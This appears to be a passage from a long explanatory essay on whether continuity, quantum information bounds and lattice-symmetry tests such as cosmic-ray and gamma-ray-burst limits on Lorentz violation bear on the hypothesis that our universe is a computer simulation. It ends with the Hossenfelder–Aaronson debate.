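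The data needed to compute a reading of a chaotic system grows in proportion to the time since the start, so a programmer who computes only what someone observes can't fix the amount in advance. If nobody looks at a patch of weather for a month, the programmer must then work forward from a state far more detailed than the reading itself. In a chaotic world without quantum mechanics, no digit would be safe to drop for ever, because a digit far down in a particle's starting position makes no difference today but determines where the particle is after enough steps.

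The programmer could drop the digits anyway and accept a history that differs from the exact one, since the inhabitants have nothing to compare it with. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, show how well this can work. They released three equal masses from rest in 1,212 arrangements, computed the motion under Newton's gravity until one mass escaped, and ran each calculation backwards to see whether it returned to the start. At about the precision of an ordinary computer, half of the runs failed to return. At an accuracy of 10⁻⁷⁰, between 1 and 2 per cent still failed. But they found no statistical difference between very crude and very precise runs in how long the masses stayed together.

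Rounding can sometimes change a system's long-term behavior. *Global Orbit Patterns for Dynamical Systems On Finite Sets* (2009) reports a trial of the rule 4x(1 − x) on a standard computer, in which 596 of 1,000 random starting points ended up stuck at exactly 0. With unrounded numbers, almost none would. A machine with finitely many states and a fixed rule must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. If our world ran on heavily rounded numbers, some chaotic systems might show it by settling into loops.

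A programmer who rounds freely also has less need for continuity, which was useful for getting y right to within ε. If any plausible y will do, as long as it fits what people have already seen, a law with jumps would work nearly as well.

### Errors in a quantum state

A defender of the argument can reply that our world is quantum mechanical and that errors in a quantum state do not grow. Quantum theory describes a system by a state, from which physicists calculate the probabilities of measurement results. The overlap of two states ranges from 0, if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty, to 1, if they are identical. The equation of motion is linear and keeps the overlap of any two states constant, as Shukla's *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026) shows. *Exploring quantum chaos with a single nuclear spin* (2017) considers two states that differ very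 slightly, with an overlap of 1 − δ². Their overlap stays at 1 − δ², so the probability of any measurement result never differs between them by more than δ.

Rounding errors add up from step to step instead of doubling. After a million steps, the total error is at most a million times that of one step, so about 20 extra binary digits are enough to offset it. The rule 4x(1 − x) would need about a million extra binary digits for the same number of steps.

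Shukla points out that this comparison is between unlike things. Quantum theory has a counterpart of a cloud of probability over many possible positions and speeds, but not of a particle's exact position and speed. Under classical mechanics, the overlap of two such clouds also never changes, however chaotic the motion. The cloud is easy to compute accurately, but in a chaotic system it soon spreads over everywhere the particle could be and is then useless for predicting where the particle is.

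The quantum state of the weather spreads in a similar way until it covers many different weathers, of which people see one. On the usual account, chance selects that one, so simulators would need random numbers, whereas simulating classical weather would need more digits. Computing the full quantum state on a classical computer would save digits but need far more memory, because describing n particles with two states each takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

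The rule about overlaps also holds only for an isolated system whose equations stay the same. Interaction with the surroundings can make two nearly identical states of a system diverge much as classical trajectories do, according to *Interpretation Neutrality in the Classical Domain of Quantum Theory* (2015). Two copies of the same state also diverge if the equations governing them differ slightly, which *Quantum Chaotic Environments, The Butterfly Effect, And Decoherence* treats as the quantum version of sensitivity to small changes. Simulators would therefore have to store the constants of the law precisely too. Even so, quantum mechanics provides the best case that our world needs only finitely many digits, because a small enough change to the state of the whole world barely changes the probabilities of later events.

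### Why every computable law is continuous

With these qualifications, our laws of physics have the property that the programmer wanted in order to save computation. But mathematicians arrived at the same property by asking what any computer could do with real numbers.

No machine can read infinitely many decimals before it answers. Dowek therefore calls a function g computable if a program can take any accuracy ε the user chooses and return an accuracy η at which it needs the input. When the user then supplies a fraction within η of x, the program must return a number within ε of g(x). Because η plays the same role as the programmer's δ, every computable function on the real numbers is continuous. *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (2016) traces this theorem to the mathematician Émile Borel in 1912. Borel had to rely on an informal idea of computation, which Alan Turing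 later made rigorous.

The function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 3 shows why the theorem holds. If x is exactly 3, every approximation of it is also an approximation of some number slightly below 3, so the program can never determine which value to output. For the same reason, no program can decide in general whether two real numbers are equal, since they may agree to a billion digits and differ in the next.

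Some continuous functions are not computable, but *On the Complexity of Real Functions* describes these as pathological cases. For the functions that physicists use, continuity and computability nearly coincide. The programmer's observation therefore shows that our laws are computable, which is the weakest of the claims that people conflate when they call the universe computational. Aaronson, in *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, compares a computable universe with a curved one. Laws can be computable without anyone outside to compute them, just as spacetime can be curved without a larger flat space to curve in.

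Even in an unsimulated world, observers would probably find that most of what they deal with changes continuously, so the likelihood ratio for continuity is close to 1. *The physical Church-Turing thesis and non deterministic computation over the real numbers* (Dowek, 2023) restates the computability of nature as the claim that no physical process can access the infinite information in a real number in a finite time. That would include eyes, thermometers and brains. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that life requires stability, so intelligence might arise only under laws where tiny changes tend not to have big effects. If a berry were food or poison depending on the last decimals of its mass, no animal could learn anything from the berries it had already eaten. Chaotic weather shows that animals can tolerate some instability, so the argument applies to most of what observers deal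 with, not all of it.

The theorem also assumes that the machine works on digits. In another theory of computation, by Blum, Cucker, Shub and Smale, a machine handles exact real numbers and can test whether two are equal. Simulators with such a machine could run laws with jumps as easily as smooth ones.

Even in our world, a system's state depends continuously on its initial state only at a fixed date. If somebody rolls a marble towards the top of a ridge, its position after ten seconds depends continuously on the strength of the push, but a tiny difference in the push can decide which valley it finally comes to rest in. Dowek notes that the final resting state of a system can be uncomputable for this reason, and that this does not contradict the claim that physics is computable up to any finite date.

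### The Planck length is not a pixel

People who think space has pixels usually have in mind the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. A proton is about 10²⁰ times as wide. The length comes from calculation, not observation. It is √(ħG/c³), the only way to combine the strength of gravity G, the speed of light c and Planck's constant divided by 2π, written ħ, into a length.

A value calculated by combining constants need not be the smallest one possible. The same three constants also combine into a mass of about 22 micrograms. Mass does not come in multiples of that amount, because atoms and electrons weigh far less.

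Physicists care about the Planck length because their present theories stop being reliable there. Seeing a detail requires light with a wavelength no longer than the detail, and light of shorter wavelength carries more energy. According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, enough energy in a small enough space forms a black hole. At around the Planck length, the light needed to see a detail would form a black hole that hid the detail. *Black Holes as a Gateway to the Quantum* (2020) arrives at the same scale by comparing two lengths that depend on mass. The quantum length, which limits how sharply one can locate a particle, shrinks as the mass grows. The gravitational length, which is the radius of a black hole of that mass, grows with the mass. The two are about equal for a mass of around 22 micrograms, where both are about the Planck length.

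Both arguments combine quantum mechanics and general relativity at a scale where nobody has tested either. Physicists have no confirmed theory of how the two fit together, and a correct one could change the conclusion. *Physics on Smallest Scales* (2012) stresses that there was no experimental signal of quantum gravity. It allows that a minimal length, if one exists, might lie anywhere between the Planck length and 10⁻¹⁹ metres, a range of 16 powers of ten.

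A limit on what anyone can measure is also different from a smallest step. A telescope cannot separate two stars that are too close together, but the sky is not made of patches the size of its blur. In string theory, one candidate for a theory of quantum gravity, the limit is a blur of this kind, because the strings themselves limit how fine a measurement can be. *Experimental Search for Quantum Gravity* (2010) explains that loop quantum gravity, a rival theory, does have a smallest unit of area. Even there, the possible results of measuring area are discrete, much like the energies an atom can have, but this does not make space a regular grid of points. A regular grid would make some directions different from others, and Aaronson thinks physicists would have noticed that long ago.

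### How much information a region can hold

The evidence for finite information is better. Quantum mechanics limits how sharply a particle's position and momentum (its mass times its velocity) can both be defined. According to Shukla, the number of states that a measurement can tell apart for motion along a line is about the range of positions times the range of momenta, divided by Planck's constant. An electron on a wire one centimetre long, moving at no more than one metre per second in either direction, has about 27 such states. This is true even if the wire is perfectly smooth, because the states are waves that fit exactly between its ends, and only 27 of them fall within that speed limit.

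This count depends on the speed limit, and without any limit on energy the number of states is infinite. Fields add more states, since the electromagnetic field can vibrate at ever shorter wavelengths in every region of space. Aaronson points out that the number of qubits needed to describe a bounded region becomes finite only when the theory includes gravity. Gravity limits this number because a region with too much energy collapses into a black hole.

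*An elementary introduction to the Holographic Principle* distinguishes two limits that physicists call the "Bekenstein bound". Jacob Bekenstein proposed the original one in 1981. It says that an object with total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R has an entropy of at most 2πkRE/ħc, where k is the constant that relates entropy to numbers of states. This is equivalent to 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits of information. The other limit depends only on the sphere's surface area. It is looser, but easier to apply to space in general.

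The entropy of ordinary matter is far below both Bekenstein's original limit and the area limit. For example, a kilogram of water at room temperature has an entropy equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁶ bits. For a sphere of radius 10 centimetres containing that water, Bekenstein's original limit allows about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits, using the energy that corresponds to the water's mass, and the area limit allows about 1.7 × 10⁶⁸ bits.

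The area limit follows from a thought experiment in *Twenty Years of Debate with Stephen*. A shell of light falls in on a ball of space, whatever the ball contains, with just enough energy to turn the whole ball into a black hole. Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had worked out that a black hole's entropy is a quarter of its surface area, measured in squares one Planck length on each side. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the ball cannot have had more entropy than that to begin with.

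A square metre contains about 3.8 × 10⁶⁹ of these tiny squares. A quarter of that, converted to bits, is about 1.4 × 10⁶⁹, which gives Aaronson's figure of roughly 10⁶⁹ qubits per square metre of surface. For the observable universe, he uses the fact that its expansion is speeding up. Galaxies more than about 20 billion light years away are receding from us faster than light, and signals they send now will never reach us. A sphere of that radius has a surface area of about 4.5 × 10⁵³ square metres. At 10⁶⁹ qubits per square metre, that gives a few times 10¹²² qubits, which Aaronson rounds to 10¹²².

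The larger of these figures assumes that the cosmological constant, which drives the accelerating expansion, really is constant. If it faded away, the horizon would keep growing and so would the limit. Both figures assume that there is a shortest wavelength below which the theory does not count vibrations, that the second law applies to black holes, and that black hole entropy counts every state a region could be in, including states of matter that nobody has discovered. Aaronson trusts the limit because it follows from the second law and careful thought experiments. The physicist Davies, in *The Implications of a Cosmological Information Bound for Complexity, Quantum Information*, calls it a conjecture without a general proof, although he builds an account of physical law on it that involves no simulators. A commenter asked Aaronson whether anyone should be surer of the second law near black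 holes than nineteenth-century physicists were of Newton's rules for moving observers, which relativity overturned. Aaronson also stresses that 10¹²² is an upper bound and possibly an extremely loose one.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the result is a poor fit for space made of pixels. The black hole argument makes the information in a region grow with its surface area, not its volume. *The Holographic Principle for General Backgrounds* describes the natural guess that space divides into cubes one Planck length across, each holding a few bits, which would make the information grow with volume. *The holographic principle* gives the ratio of volume to area, in Planck units, as 10²⁰ for a proton and 10⁴¹ for the Earth. Either the cubes don't exist, or most of their bits could never vary independently. A simulator who stored one number for each cube would waste nearly all of the memory.

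A system that holds finite information can also need infinitely many digits to describe its state. The state of a single qubit is like an arrow that can point in any direction in space, and specifying that direction takes real numbers. Physicists count a qubit as one unit of information because a measurement gives one of only two results, and can tell two arrows apart with certainty only if they point in opposite directions. The universe could therefore consist of 10¹²² qubits while every quantity in its equations varied smoothly.

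### Continuity and discreteness as rival signatures

Some people take discreteness as a sign of a simulation instead, because they think a world made of smallest steps must run on bits. But if the world must be either continuous or discrete, finding that it is continuous and finding that it is discrete cannot both raise the probability of a simulation. Suppose someone puts that probability at 20 per cent and thinks physics is equally likely to prove continuous or discrete. If continuity would raise it to 30 per cent, discreteness must lower it to 10.

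Allowing for a third kind of world, whose laws jump wildly, removes this conflict only temporarily. Physicists have known for centuries that our world is not of that kind, and once we take this into account, only continuity and discreteness remain.

Whether either discovery should raise or lower the probability that we live in a simulation depends on what the simulators are like. A programmer who fills in detail on demand and lets the inhabitants magnify without end needs continuous laws. A programmer who stores every quantity in full on a digital machine would prefer smallest steps and doesn't need continuity, because, as Dowek observes, any rule on finitely many possible states is a finite table, however wildly its entries jump. We can gain real evidence if we choose between these two programmers before seeing the physics, but we must then lower the probability if the physics turns out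 the other way. If we choose afterward, we will find support for a simulation in either kind of world.

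## Whether a finite grid can keep the symmetries we observe

A programmer who stores every quantity in smallest steps has to arrange the steps somehow, most obviously in a grid. A king on a chessboard needs seven moves to get from one edge to the opposite edge, and also seven to get from corner to corner, although that distance is 1.4 times as long. If the cells of a simulated world passed signals to their neighbours the way a king moves, the fastest signals would travel 1.4 times as fast along the diagonals as along the rows. Making the cells smaller would not change this ratio.

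A grid therefore gives a world finite detail but breaks its symmetry. The grid's rows and diagonals are special directions, which breaks the symmetry under rotation. The grid also has a state of rest, which breaks the other part of Lorentz invariance, the symmetry between observers moving at different constant velocities. In special relativity a moving ruler is shorter than the same ruler at rest, but a fixed grid cannot contract for one traveller and keep its spacing for another. So if our world gets its finite precision from a grid, its symmetries can only be approximate, and physicists can look for the places where they fail.

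### Why long waves hardly notice a grid

The atoms in table salt form a cubic grid, yet light passes through a salt crystal at the same speed in every direction. In two dimensions, a wave's speed depends on its momentum along each axis of the grid, k₁ and k₂. For waves much longer than the grid spacing, only the squares and products of these numbers matter, so the speed depends on an expression of the form A·k₁² + B·k₁k₂ + C·k₂². A square grid looks the same after a quarter turn, which swaps the axes, so A must equal C. It also looks the same in a mirror, which changes the sign of k₁, so B must be zero. That leaves A·(k₁² + k₂²), which is the same for every direction.

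The grid's special directions first appear in the fourth powers, k₁⁴ + k₂⁴. Compared with the main term, these shrink as the square of the ratio of grid spacing to wavelength, so a wave ten times as long shows a hundredth of the effect. *Quantum Gravity Phenomenology and Lorentz Violation* calls the kind of rotational symmetry that appears at long wavelengths "accidental". The grid's cruder symmetry guarantees it, so nobody has to build it in.

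### The universe as an early lattice calculation

The proposal Davoudi described at the museum debate is to look for short waves instead. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, start from calculations that physicists already run. To compute how the strong force binds quarks, physicists replace a piece of space and time a few femtometres wide (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, slightly more than the radius of a proton) with a grid of points about 0.05 to 0.2 femtometres apart.

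The computation needed grows as the fifth power of the grid's width and the inverse sixth power of its spacing, so halving the spacing multiplies it by 64. Beane and colleagues plotted the growth of such calculations from 1999 and extrapolated the trend to grids as wide as a cell and a human. At the same spacing, a grid one metre wide would need about 3 × 10⁷¹ times as much computation as one five femtometres wide, or nearly 240 doublings. They acknowledge that the extrapolation assumes computers will keep improving at the same rate.

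Beane and colleagues then assume that the simulators, like human physicists, began with the method that needs the least computing. This means a cubic grid with equal steps in time, and a method for representing matter that the physicist Kenneth Wilson devised in the 1970s, without the later corrections that reduce its errors. They concede that probably only the very earliest universe simulations would be so crude, since adding the corrections is already easy.

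On such a grid, the relation between energy and momentum changes. In special relativity, a particle without mass has an energy E equal to its momentum, in suitable units, whatever its direction. On a grid with spacing b, a massless particle that carries a force obeys

sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk₁/2) + sin²(bk₂/2) + sin²(bk₃/2).

For small momenta, sinh and sin are almost equal to the numbers inside them, and the formula turns into that of relativity. Worked out for a particle moving along an edge of the cubes and for one moving along their long diagonal, with energy and momentum in units of 1/b, it gives:

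| Momentum | Energy in relativity | Energy along an edge | Energy along the long diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10000 | 0.09992 | 0.09994 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.76 | 2.18 |

Unlike in relativity, the energy of such a particle also has a maximum, about 1.76 units along an edge and 2.63 along the long diagonal.

### Three bounds on the spacing

Particle physicists state very short lengths as energies, in GeV. A proton at rest has an energy of about 0.94 GeV. A grid spacing of 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres corresponds to 1 GeV, and a spacing a thousand times smaller corresponds to 1,000 GeV, so a higher "inverse spacing" means a finer grid.

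Beane and colleagues derived one bound from the muon, a heavier relative of the electron that behaves like a tiny magnet. Wilson's recipe increases the magnet's strength by an amount proportional to the muon's mass times the grid spacing. In 2012, the measured strength exceeded the prediction by about three parts in a billion. If a grid caused the whole difference, its inverse spacing would be about 4 × 10⁷ GeV.

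That difference has since disappeared. The least certain part of the prediction comes from quarks that appear and vanish around the muon. Theorists used to infer this part from collisions between electrons and positrons, but in 2025 the international group that maintains the prediction switched to lattice calculations (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, 2025). According to *Precision Muon Physics* (2026), the quark contribution rose from 6,931 to 7,132 in units of 10⁻¹¹, which alone closes about 70 per cent of the gap that Beane and colleagues used. Fermilab's *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) finds its measurement fully compatible with the new prediction. It adds that theorists must still explain why the collision data and the lattice calculations disagree.

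Muon measurements now show no sign of a grid, but they do limit how coarse one could be. The prediction is uncertain by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a grid made by Wilson's recipe would need an inverse spacing above roughly 10⁸ GeV to go undetected.

The next bound comes from the fine-structure constant, the number near 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism. Physicists can derive it from the magnetism of the electron and from the recoil of rubidium atoms that absorb light, and a grid would alter the first much more than the second. The two values agreed to a few parts in ten billion, which puts the grid's inverse spacing above 4 × 10⁸ GeV. Beane and colleagues also considered the energy levels of hydrogen but rejected them as a test, because a grid with an inverse spacing of 10⁸ GeV would shift the levels by about 10⁻²⁶ electronvolts, far too little to measure.

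Their tightest bound comes from cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the atmosphere. Very few arrive with more than about 10¹¹ GeV. The usual explanation is that protons with more energy lose it in collisions with the faint microwave radiation that fills space. But a grid would also limit particle energies, to roughly the inverse of its spacing. Since cosmic rays do reach about 10¹¹ GeV, the inverse spacing cannot be much lower than that, so the spacing would be at most about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres.

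If the grid itself caused the cut-off, the most energetic cosmic rays would arrive in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube, because their maximum energy would be about 1.5 times as high along the cube's long diagonals as along its edges. No observatory has reported such a pattern. If the grid is much finer, microwave radiation keeps the particles below the energies at which the pattern would be visible. Beane and colleagues expect a grid of another shape to produce a pattern with that grid's symmetry. They also caution that rotational symmetry could fail for other reasons, such as a field that fills space and points one way.

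### A grid at the Planck length

Few people who picture space as pixels have in mind a grid as coarse as 10¹¹ GeV. The Planck length corresponds to about 10¹⁹ GeV. Since the effect of a cubic grid grows as the square of the energy divided by the inverse spacing, a cosmic ray of 10¹¹ GeV on a Planck-scale grid would depart from relativity by about

(10¹¹ / 10¹⁹)² = 10⁻¹⁶.

Observatories measure the energy of such a particle to perhaps one part in ten, so no direct measurement could reveal a departure of 10⁻¹⁶. Some reactions are more sensitive to it. At that energy, a proton's mass contributes only about 4 × 10⁻²³ of its total energy, and whether a reaction can happen at all may depend on contributions that small. The departure is millions of times larger.

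Whether such a reaction would reveal the grid depends on how much the grid's effects on the energies before and after it cancel out. Beane and colleagues found that these effects nearly cancel when a proton absorbs a microwave photon and turns into a heavier particle. For the decay of a very fast neutral pion into two photons, they do not cancel, and the pion could become stable. Observations of the particle showers that cosmic rays set off in the atmosphere might therefore test for even a Planck-scale grid. Beane and colleagues call for more refined calculations, especially for particles made of quarks.

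Light from distant explosions provides a cleaner test. On a cubic grid, short-wavelength light travels slightly slower than long-wavelength light. On 9 October 2022 the LHAASO detector in China recorded photons above 10⁴ GeV from GRB 221009A, the brightest gamma-ray burst ever seen, whose light had travelled for about two billion years. On a Planck-scale cubic grid, a 10⁴ GeV photon would have arrived about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds late. If the slowing were instead proportional to the energy, the photon would have been nearly a minute late, a delay astronomers could detect.

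This is why the limits on the two kinds of slowing differ so much. Xi and Shu (2025), in *Constraints on Lorentz Invariance Violation from GRB 221009A Using the DisCan Method*, looked for the amount of slowing that, when corrected for, made the burst's light curve sharpest. For slowing proportional to energy, they put the scale of any effect above 5.4 × 10¹⁹ GeV, more than four times the Planck energy. For slowing proportional to the square of the energy, the limit is about 10¹³ GeV. A grid that looks the same in a mirror produces only this second kind. On the usual definition of the scale, the limit means an inverse spacing of at least 3 × 10¹² GeV, or a spacing below about 6 × 10⁻²⁹ metres. That is about thirty times tighter than the 2012 cosmic-ray bound, but still nearly four million Planck lengths.

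*Probes for String-Inspired Foam, Lorentz, and CPT Violations in Astrophysics* (2025) reports evidence against a constant speed of light from gamma-ray burst photons, at 3.1 standard deviations, a result that chance would produce about once in 500 tries. The paper attributes the effect to a foam-like structure of spacetime in string theory and argues that the speed of neutrinos also varies in proportion to their energy. Xi and Shu's limit nearly rules out an effect of that kind in light, and a mirror-symmetric grid would not produce one anyway.

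### Quantum corrections

Collins, Perez and colleagues (2004) argue in *Lorentz invariance and quantum gravity* that making a grid in real space and time very fine is not enough to hide its asymmetry, because quantum effects carry that asymmetry to ordinary energies.

In quantum theory, a particle in flight continually emits and reabsorbs other particles. To find its energy, physicists add up the contributions of these short-lived particles at every momentum the theory allows. For the terms that matter here, each tenfold range of momentum contributes about as much as the next, so the highest momenta cannot be ignored. A grid's asymmetry is greatest at those momenta, so it also affects the total.

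Collins and colleagues worked this out for a simple theory in which some feature of spacetime cuts off the high momenta in one particular frame of rest. The violation comes out as

ξ = g²/(6π²) × (1 + a positive number that depends on how sharply the cut-off sets in),

where g is the strength of the force between the particles. With g equal to 1, ξ is at least 1.7 per cent, and the particle's top speed changes by a quarter of ξ. The spacing of the grid does not appear in the formula, so a finer grid gives the same violation.

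The accidental symmetry of a cubic grid does not prevent this. It makes the top speed of each kind of particle the same in all directions, but different kinds can still have different top speeds. Since different particles feel forces of different strengths, Collins and colleagues expect their top speeds to differ by 0.1 to 10 per cent. The observed top speeds agree to better than one part in 10²⁰.

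One solution is to choose the theory's constants so that they cancel the violation. The cancellation must be accurate to about 18 digits for every kind of particle, which Collins and colleagues consider unacceptable in a fundamental theory. Simulators might accept it. If their electrons ran half a per cent too fast, they could adjust a constant, as lattice physicists do all the time. But they would first need to calculate the correction to 18 digits, and that would take a lot of computation, which they may be trying to save.

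A symmetry that forbids the dangerous terms could also prevent large violations. *Small Lorentz violations in quantum gravity* (2011) repeated the calculation on a grid with equal steps in space and time, and the large violation vanished. The algebra is the same as for the square grid, with time as a fourth axis. But the calculation used "Euclidean" time, a mathematical device that makes time behave like another direction of space. *Comment on "Small Lorentz violations in quantum gravity"* (2011) objected that in real time no symmetry of the grid exchanges a step in time with a step in space, so the large effect should return. The original paper had found that it returns when only space has a grid. A regular grid also cannot have the symmetries of real spacetime. *Quantum Gravity Phenomenology and Lorentz Violation* explains that those symmetries would give each point infinitely many equivalent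 neighbours.

Beane and colleagues rely on the Euclidean protection when they set this problem aside. Lattice calculations of the strong force do use Euclidean time, and they work very well, but they do not play out events one after another. A commenter on Aaronson's blog noted that physicists run many simulations, each of which looks nothing like what happens in nature, and then extract the physics from all of them with a sophisticated analysis. The commenter concluded that there is no single simulation for us to live in. Aaronson replied that if God has to run many trials to estimate our world's averages, this may be only "an implementation detail". He may be right, but if the simulators instead compute our world moment by moment on a grid, they lose the protection and must tune.

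### Left-handed particles

Physicists have recently overcome another obstacle to putting the laws of physics on a grid. The weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, acts on left-handed particles and mostly ignores their right-handed counterparts. A particle is left-handed if it spins the way the fingers of a left hand curl when the thumb points along its motion. Putting left-handed particles on a grid gives them unwanted right-handed partners.

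The twins appear because a grid replaces a matter particle's momentum k by something like sin(bk)/b. This is zero at k = 0, as it should be for a particle at rest, but it is also zero at k = π/b, where the equations describe another particle. With two zeros for each of the four dimensions of space and time, one particle becomes 16, half of them left-handed and half right-handed. Physicists call this fermion doubling, and a finer grid does not remove it. The physicist David Tong presented it in a lecture as a refutation of the simulation hypothesis, though Aaronson reports that Tong admitted this was "clickbait".

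Wilson's recipe removes the twins by making them extremely heavy, but the term that does so mixes left and right. The same term causes the extra magnetism that Beane and colleagues looked for in the muon and the electron. They note that on a grid that keeps left and right apart, the extra magnetism is zero or tiny. Simulators could hardly have used Wilson's plain recipe for the whole of a world with a weak force, so the two bounds from magnetism mostly exclude simulators who could not have made our world. The bounds from cosmic rays and gamma-ray bursts come from the relation between energy and momentum, so they apply whether or not the grid keeps left and right apart.

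In 2012 nobody knew how to put the weak force on a grid. Craig (2026), in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, has shown that it can be done for the whole Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and every force except gravity. Physicists already had grid equations that keep left-handed and right-handed particles apart, but in those equations the set of allowed left-handed states changes whenever the force fields change. They did not know how to match the states up consistently across those changes. Craig does this by comparing the grid with finer and finer ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model led the proof, and the proof checker Lean verified its mathematics. Craig describes the result as "one of principle, rather than practice".

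*A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (Witten, 2026) gives a variant in which only the forces are defined on the grid. A computer stores them as finitely many numbers, one for each link between neighbouring points, and fills in smooth fields between the links. The matter particles move through these fields as if there were no grid, so no twins appear. Witten shows that a computer could evaluate this theory in principle. In practice, the standard method draws random samples in proportion to their weights, which does not work here because the weights are not positive numbers and so cannot serve as probabilities.

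Lootens and Singh (2026), in *Simulating a chiral gauge theory*, ran the first simulation of a theory whose force treats left and right differently, in one dimension of space. They found a value of 1.002 for a number that characterises the theory's low-energy behaviour and is predicted to be 1. There is still no practical method for simulating the full Standard Model, and gravity has no accepted grid version, but the weak force no longer rules out a finite grid.

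### Discrete worlds that keep the symmetry

Some physicists have tried to build discrete worlds without giving up relativity. In a quantum cellular automaton, the quantum version of the row of a million cells, each cell holds a few qubits, and at every tick the same reversible rule updates each cell from its neighbours. *Quantum Electrodynamics from Quantum Cellular Automata* (2025) describes how such automata reproduce the equations for electrons and light at long wavelengths. They recover Lorentz invariance only in this limit, and the paper mentions a proposal to look for the remaining violation by scattering neutrons from crystals. The models are still at an early stage. *Non-abelian quantum cellular automata* (2026) treats a force of the same mathematical type as the weak force, but in one dimension of space, and physicists are still working on fermion doubling in automata. Since an automaton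 runs in real time, the argument of Collins and colleagues should apply to it once its particles interact.

Null results cannot rule these automata out. *Bounds on QCA Lattice Spacing from Data on Lorentz Violation* (2025) acknowledges that they only lower the upper limit on the lattice spacing. Its bound lies near the Planck scale, and it suggests that this may not be a coincidence, since no tighter bound would be possible if spacetime were discrete at that scale. That inference is weak, because experiments that reached the scale of a real grid would begin to detect Lorentz violations, and so far they have only produced tighter null results.

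Causal sets keep Lorentz invariance by giving up the regular grid. Their points are events in spacetime, scattered at random with a fixed average number per unit of spacetime volume. A causal set consists only of these events and a record of which could have influenced which others. Observers moving relative to one another disagree about lengths and durations, but they agree about spacetime volumes and about what can influence what, so the rule for scattering the points favours none of them.

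A random process that favors no direction can still produce a result that picks one out. Raindrops fall on a pavement without preferring any direction, but once they have fallen, the nearest drop to any given drop lies in a particular direction. *Discreteness without symmetry breaking* proves that a random scattering of points in spacetime does not pick out a state of motion in the same way. Roughly, if a rule could derive a preferred velocity from the points, every velocity would have to be equally likely, because the process treats them all alike. But the possible velocities form a space of infinite volume, as *The causal set approach to quantum gravity* (2019) explains, and a total probability of 1 cannot be spread evenly over an infinite volume, so no such rule exists. A rule can exist for directions on a pavement because they form a circle, which is finite. *Symmetry-breaking and zero-one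 laws* (Dowker and Sorkin, 2019) extends the result by proving that the points do not pick out a regular grid, or a direction of time or space, either.

Collins and colleagues mention causal sets as a possible exception to their argument, and so does a later review, *Lorentz Invariance Violation and its Role in Quantum Gravity Phenomenology*. Finite detail and exact relativity are therefore compatible. However, *Discreteness without symmetry breaking* shows as a corollary that no network in which each point has finitely many neighbours can be drawn on the scattered points without breaking Lorentz invariance. A grid is easy to compute because a program can update each cell from a few nearby cells, but such a program cannot have the symmetry exactly. In a finite universe, each point would have a finite but enormous number of neighbours. Physicists have also not yet turned causal sets into a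 full quantum theory with matter.

A smallest measurable length would not by itself require a grid or scattered points either. Collins and colleagues cite an argument that such a length need not break Lorentz invariance, just as the two possible results of measuring an electron's spin do not single out any axis.

### Hossenfelder and Aaronson

In March 2017 there was a dispute over how much all this counts against the simulation hypothesis. Hossenfelder wrote on her blog, Backreaction (2017), that a discretised universe "clashes with observations" because it conflicts with special relativity. She said the effects of this conflict need not be small, and that physicists had looked for them and found nothing. She also said that nobody had recovered both general relativity and the Standard Model from qubits. In her view, people who invoke a programmer ignore how hard it is to reproduce what we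 already know.

Hossenfelder also attacked the idea that simulators could hide the grid by adding detail whenever somebody was about to notice it. She argued that they would have to know in advance what every scientist was going to test, and if they could predict that, they would not need the simulation. A commenter replied that the simulators could choose the constants so that the grid's effects stay hidden at every scale we can probe. Hossenfelder answered that this works only up to a limited precision, and asked how the programmer would know which precision somebody was about to test. This is a good objection to adding detail on demand, but it is weaker against a fixed grid, because the simulators would only have to make the grid, once at the start, finer than anything the inhabitants could ever probe.

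Aaronson agreed with her that the hypothesis is lazy and explains nothing. But he did not think Lorentz invariance was a special difficulty for it, and wrote that people should "blame it for being unfalsifiable rather than for being falsified". He argued that if a region holds only finitely many qubits, then the qubits are fundamental, and Lorentz-invariant spacetime is a description that emerges from them at low energies. He also pointed to work by Jordan, Lee and Preskill, who showed that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate some simpler quantum field theories on a grid. With a suitable grid spacing, nobody could tell such a simulation from the original.

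Aaronson then used the Church–Turing thesis to shift the burden of proof. In its physical form, the thesis is that a computer can simulate any physical process to any accuracy, given enough time and memory. He argued that if no computer could simulate the observable universe even in principle, the thesis would be false, and we would have to believe, as the physicist Roger Penrose does, that nature allows devices that solve problems no program can. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Most physicists do not want to accept that such devices are possible.

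Hossenfelder replied under his post that she had not claimed a simulation was impossible, only that nobody knows how to do it and that people who say we live in one should first show that it can be done. This clarification removes most of the disagreement. She is right that the advocates have not shown this, and Craig's proof meets only part of her demand because it leaves out gravity. Aaronson is right that a failure of today's methods would be little evidence about what is computable. In his later post on fermion doubling, he added that it would also be little evidence about whether somebody is simulating us. He had already noted in *Because you asked* that simulators might own a quantum computer, or might take a trillion years of their own time to compute one second of ours.

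They differ on whether Lorentz invariance is evidence at all, and Hossenfelder has the better case. A hypothesis that no observation could refute can still become less probable. Suppose someone gives the simulation hypothesis a probability of 20 per cent and thinks that half of all simulated worlds would run on a grid coarse enough for us to have noticed by now. If unsimulated worlds have exact symmetry, the symmetry we observe is half as likely in a simulated world as in an unsimulated one, and the probability falls to about 11 per cent. Someone who thinks that hardly any simulators would use such a grid should barely change their estimate. The observations cannot bring the probability to zero, because simulators could have used a finer grid or none.

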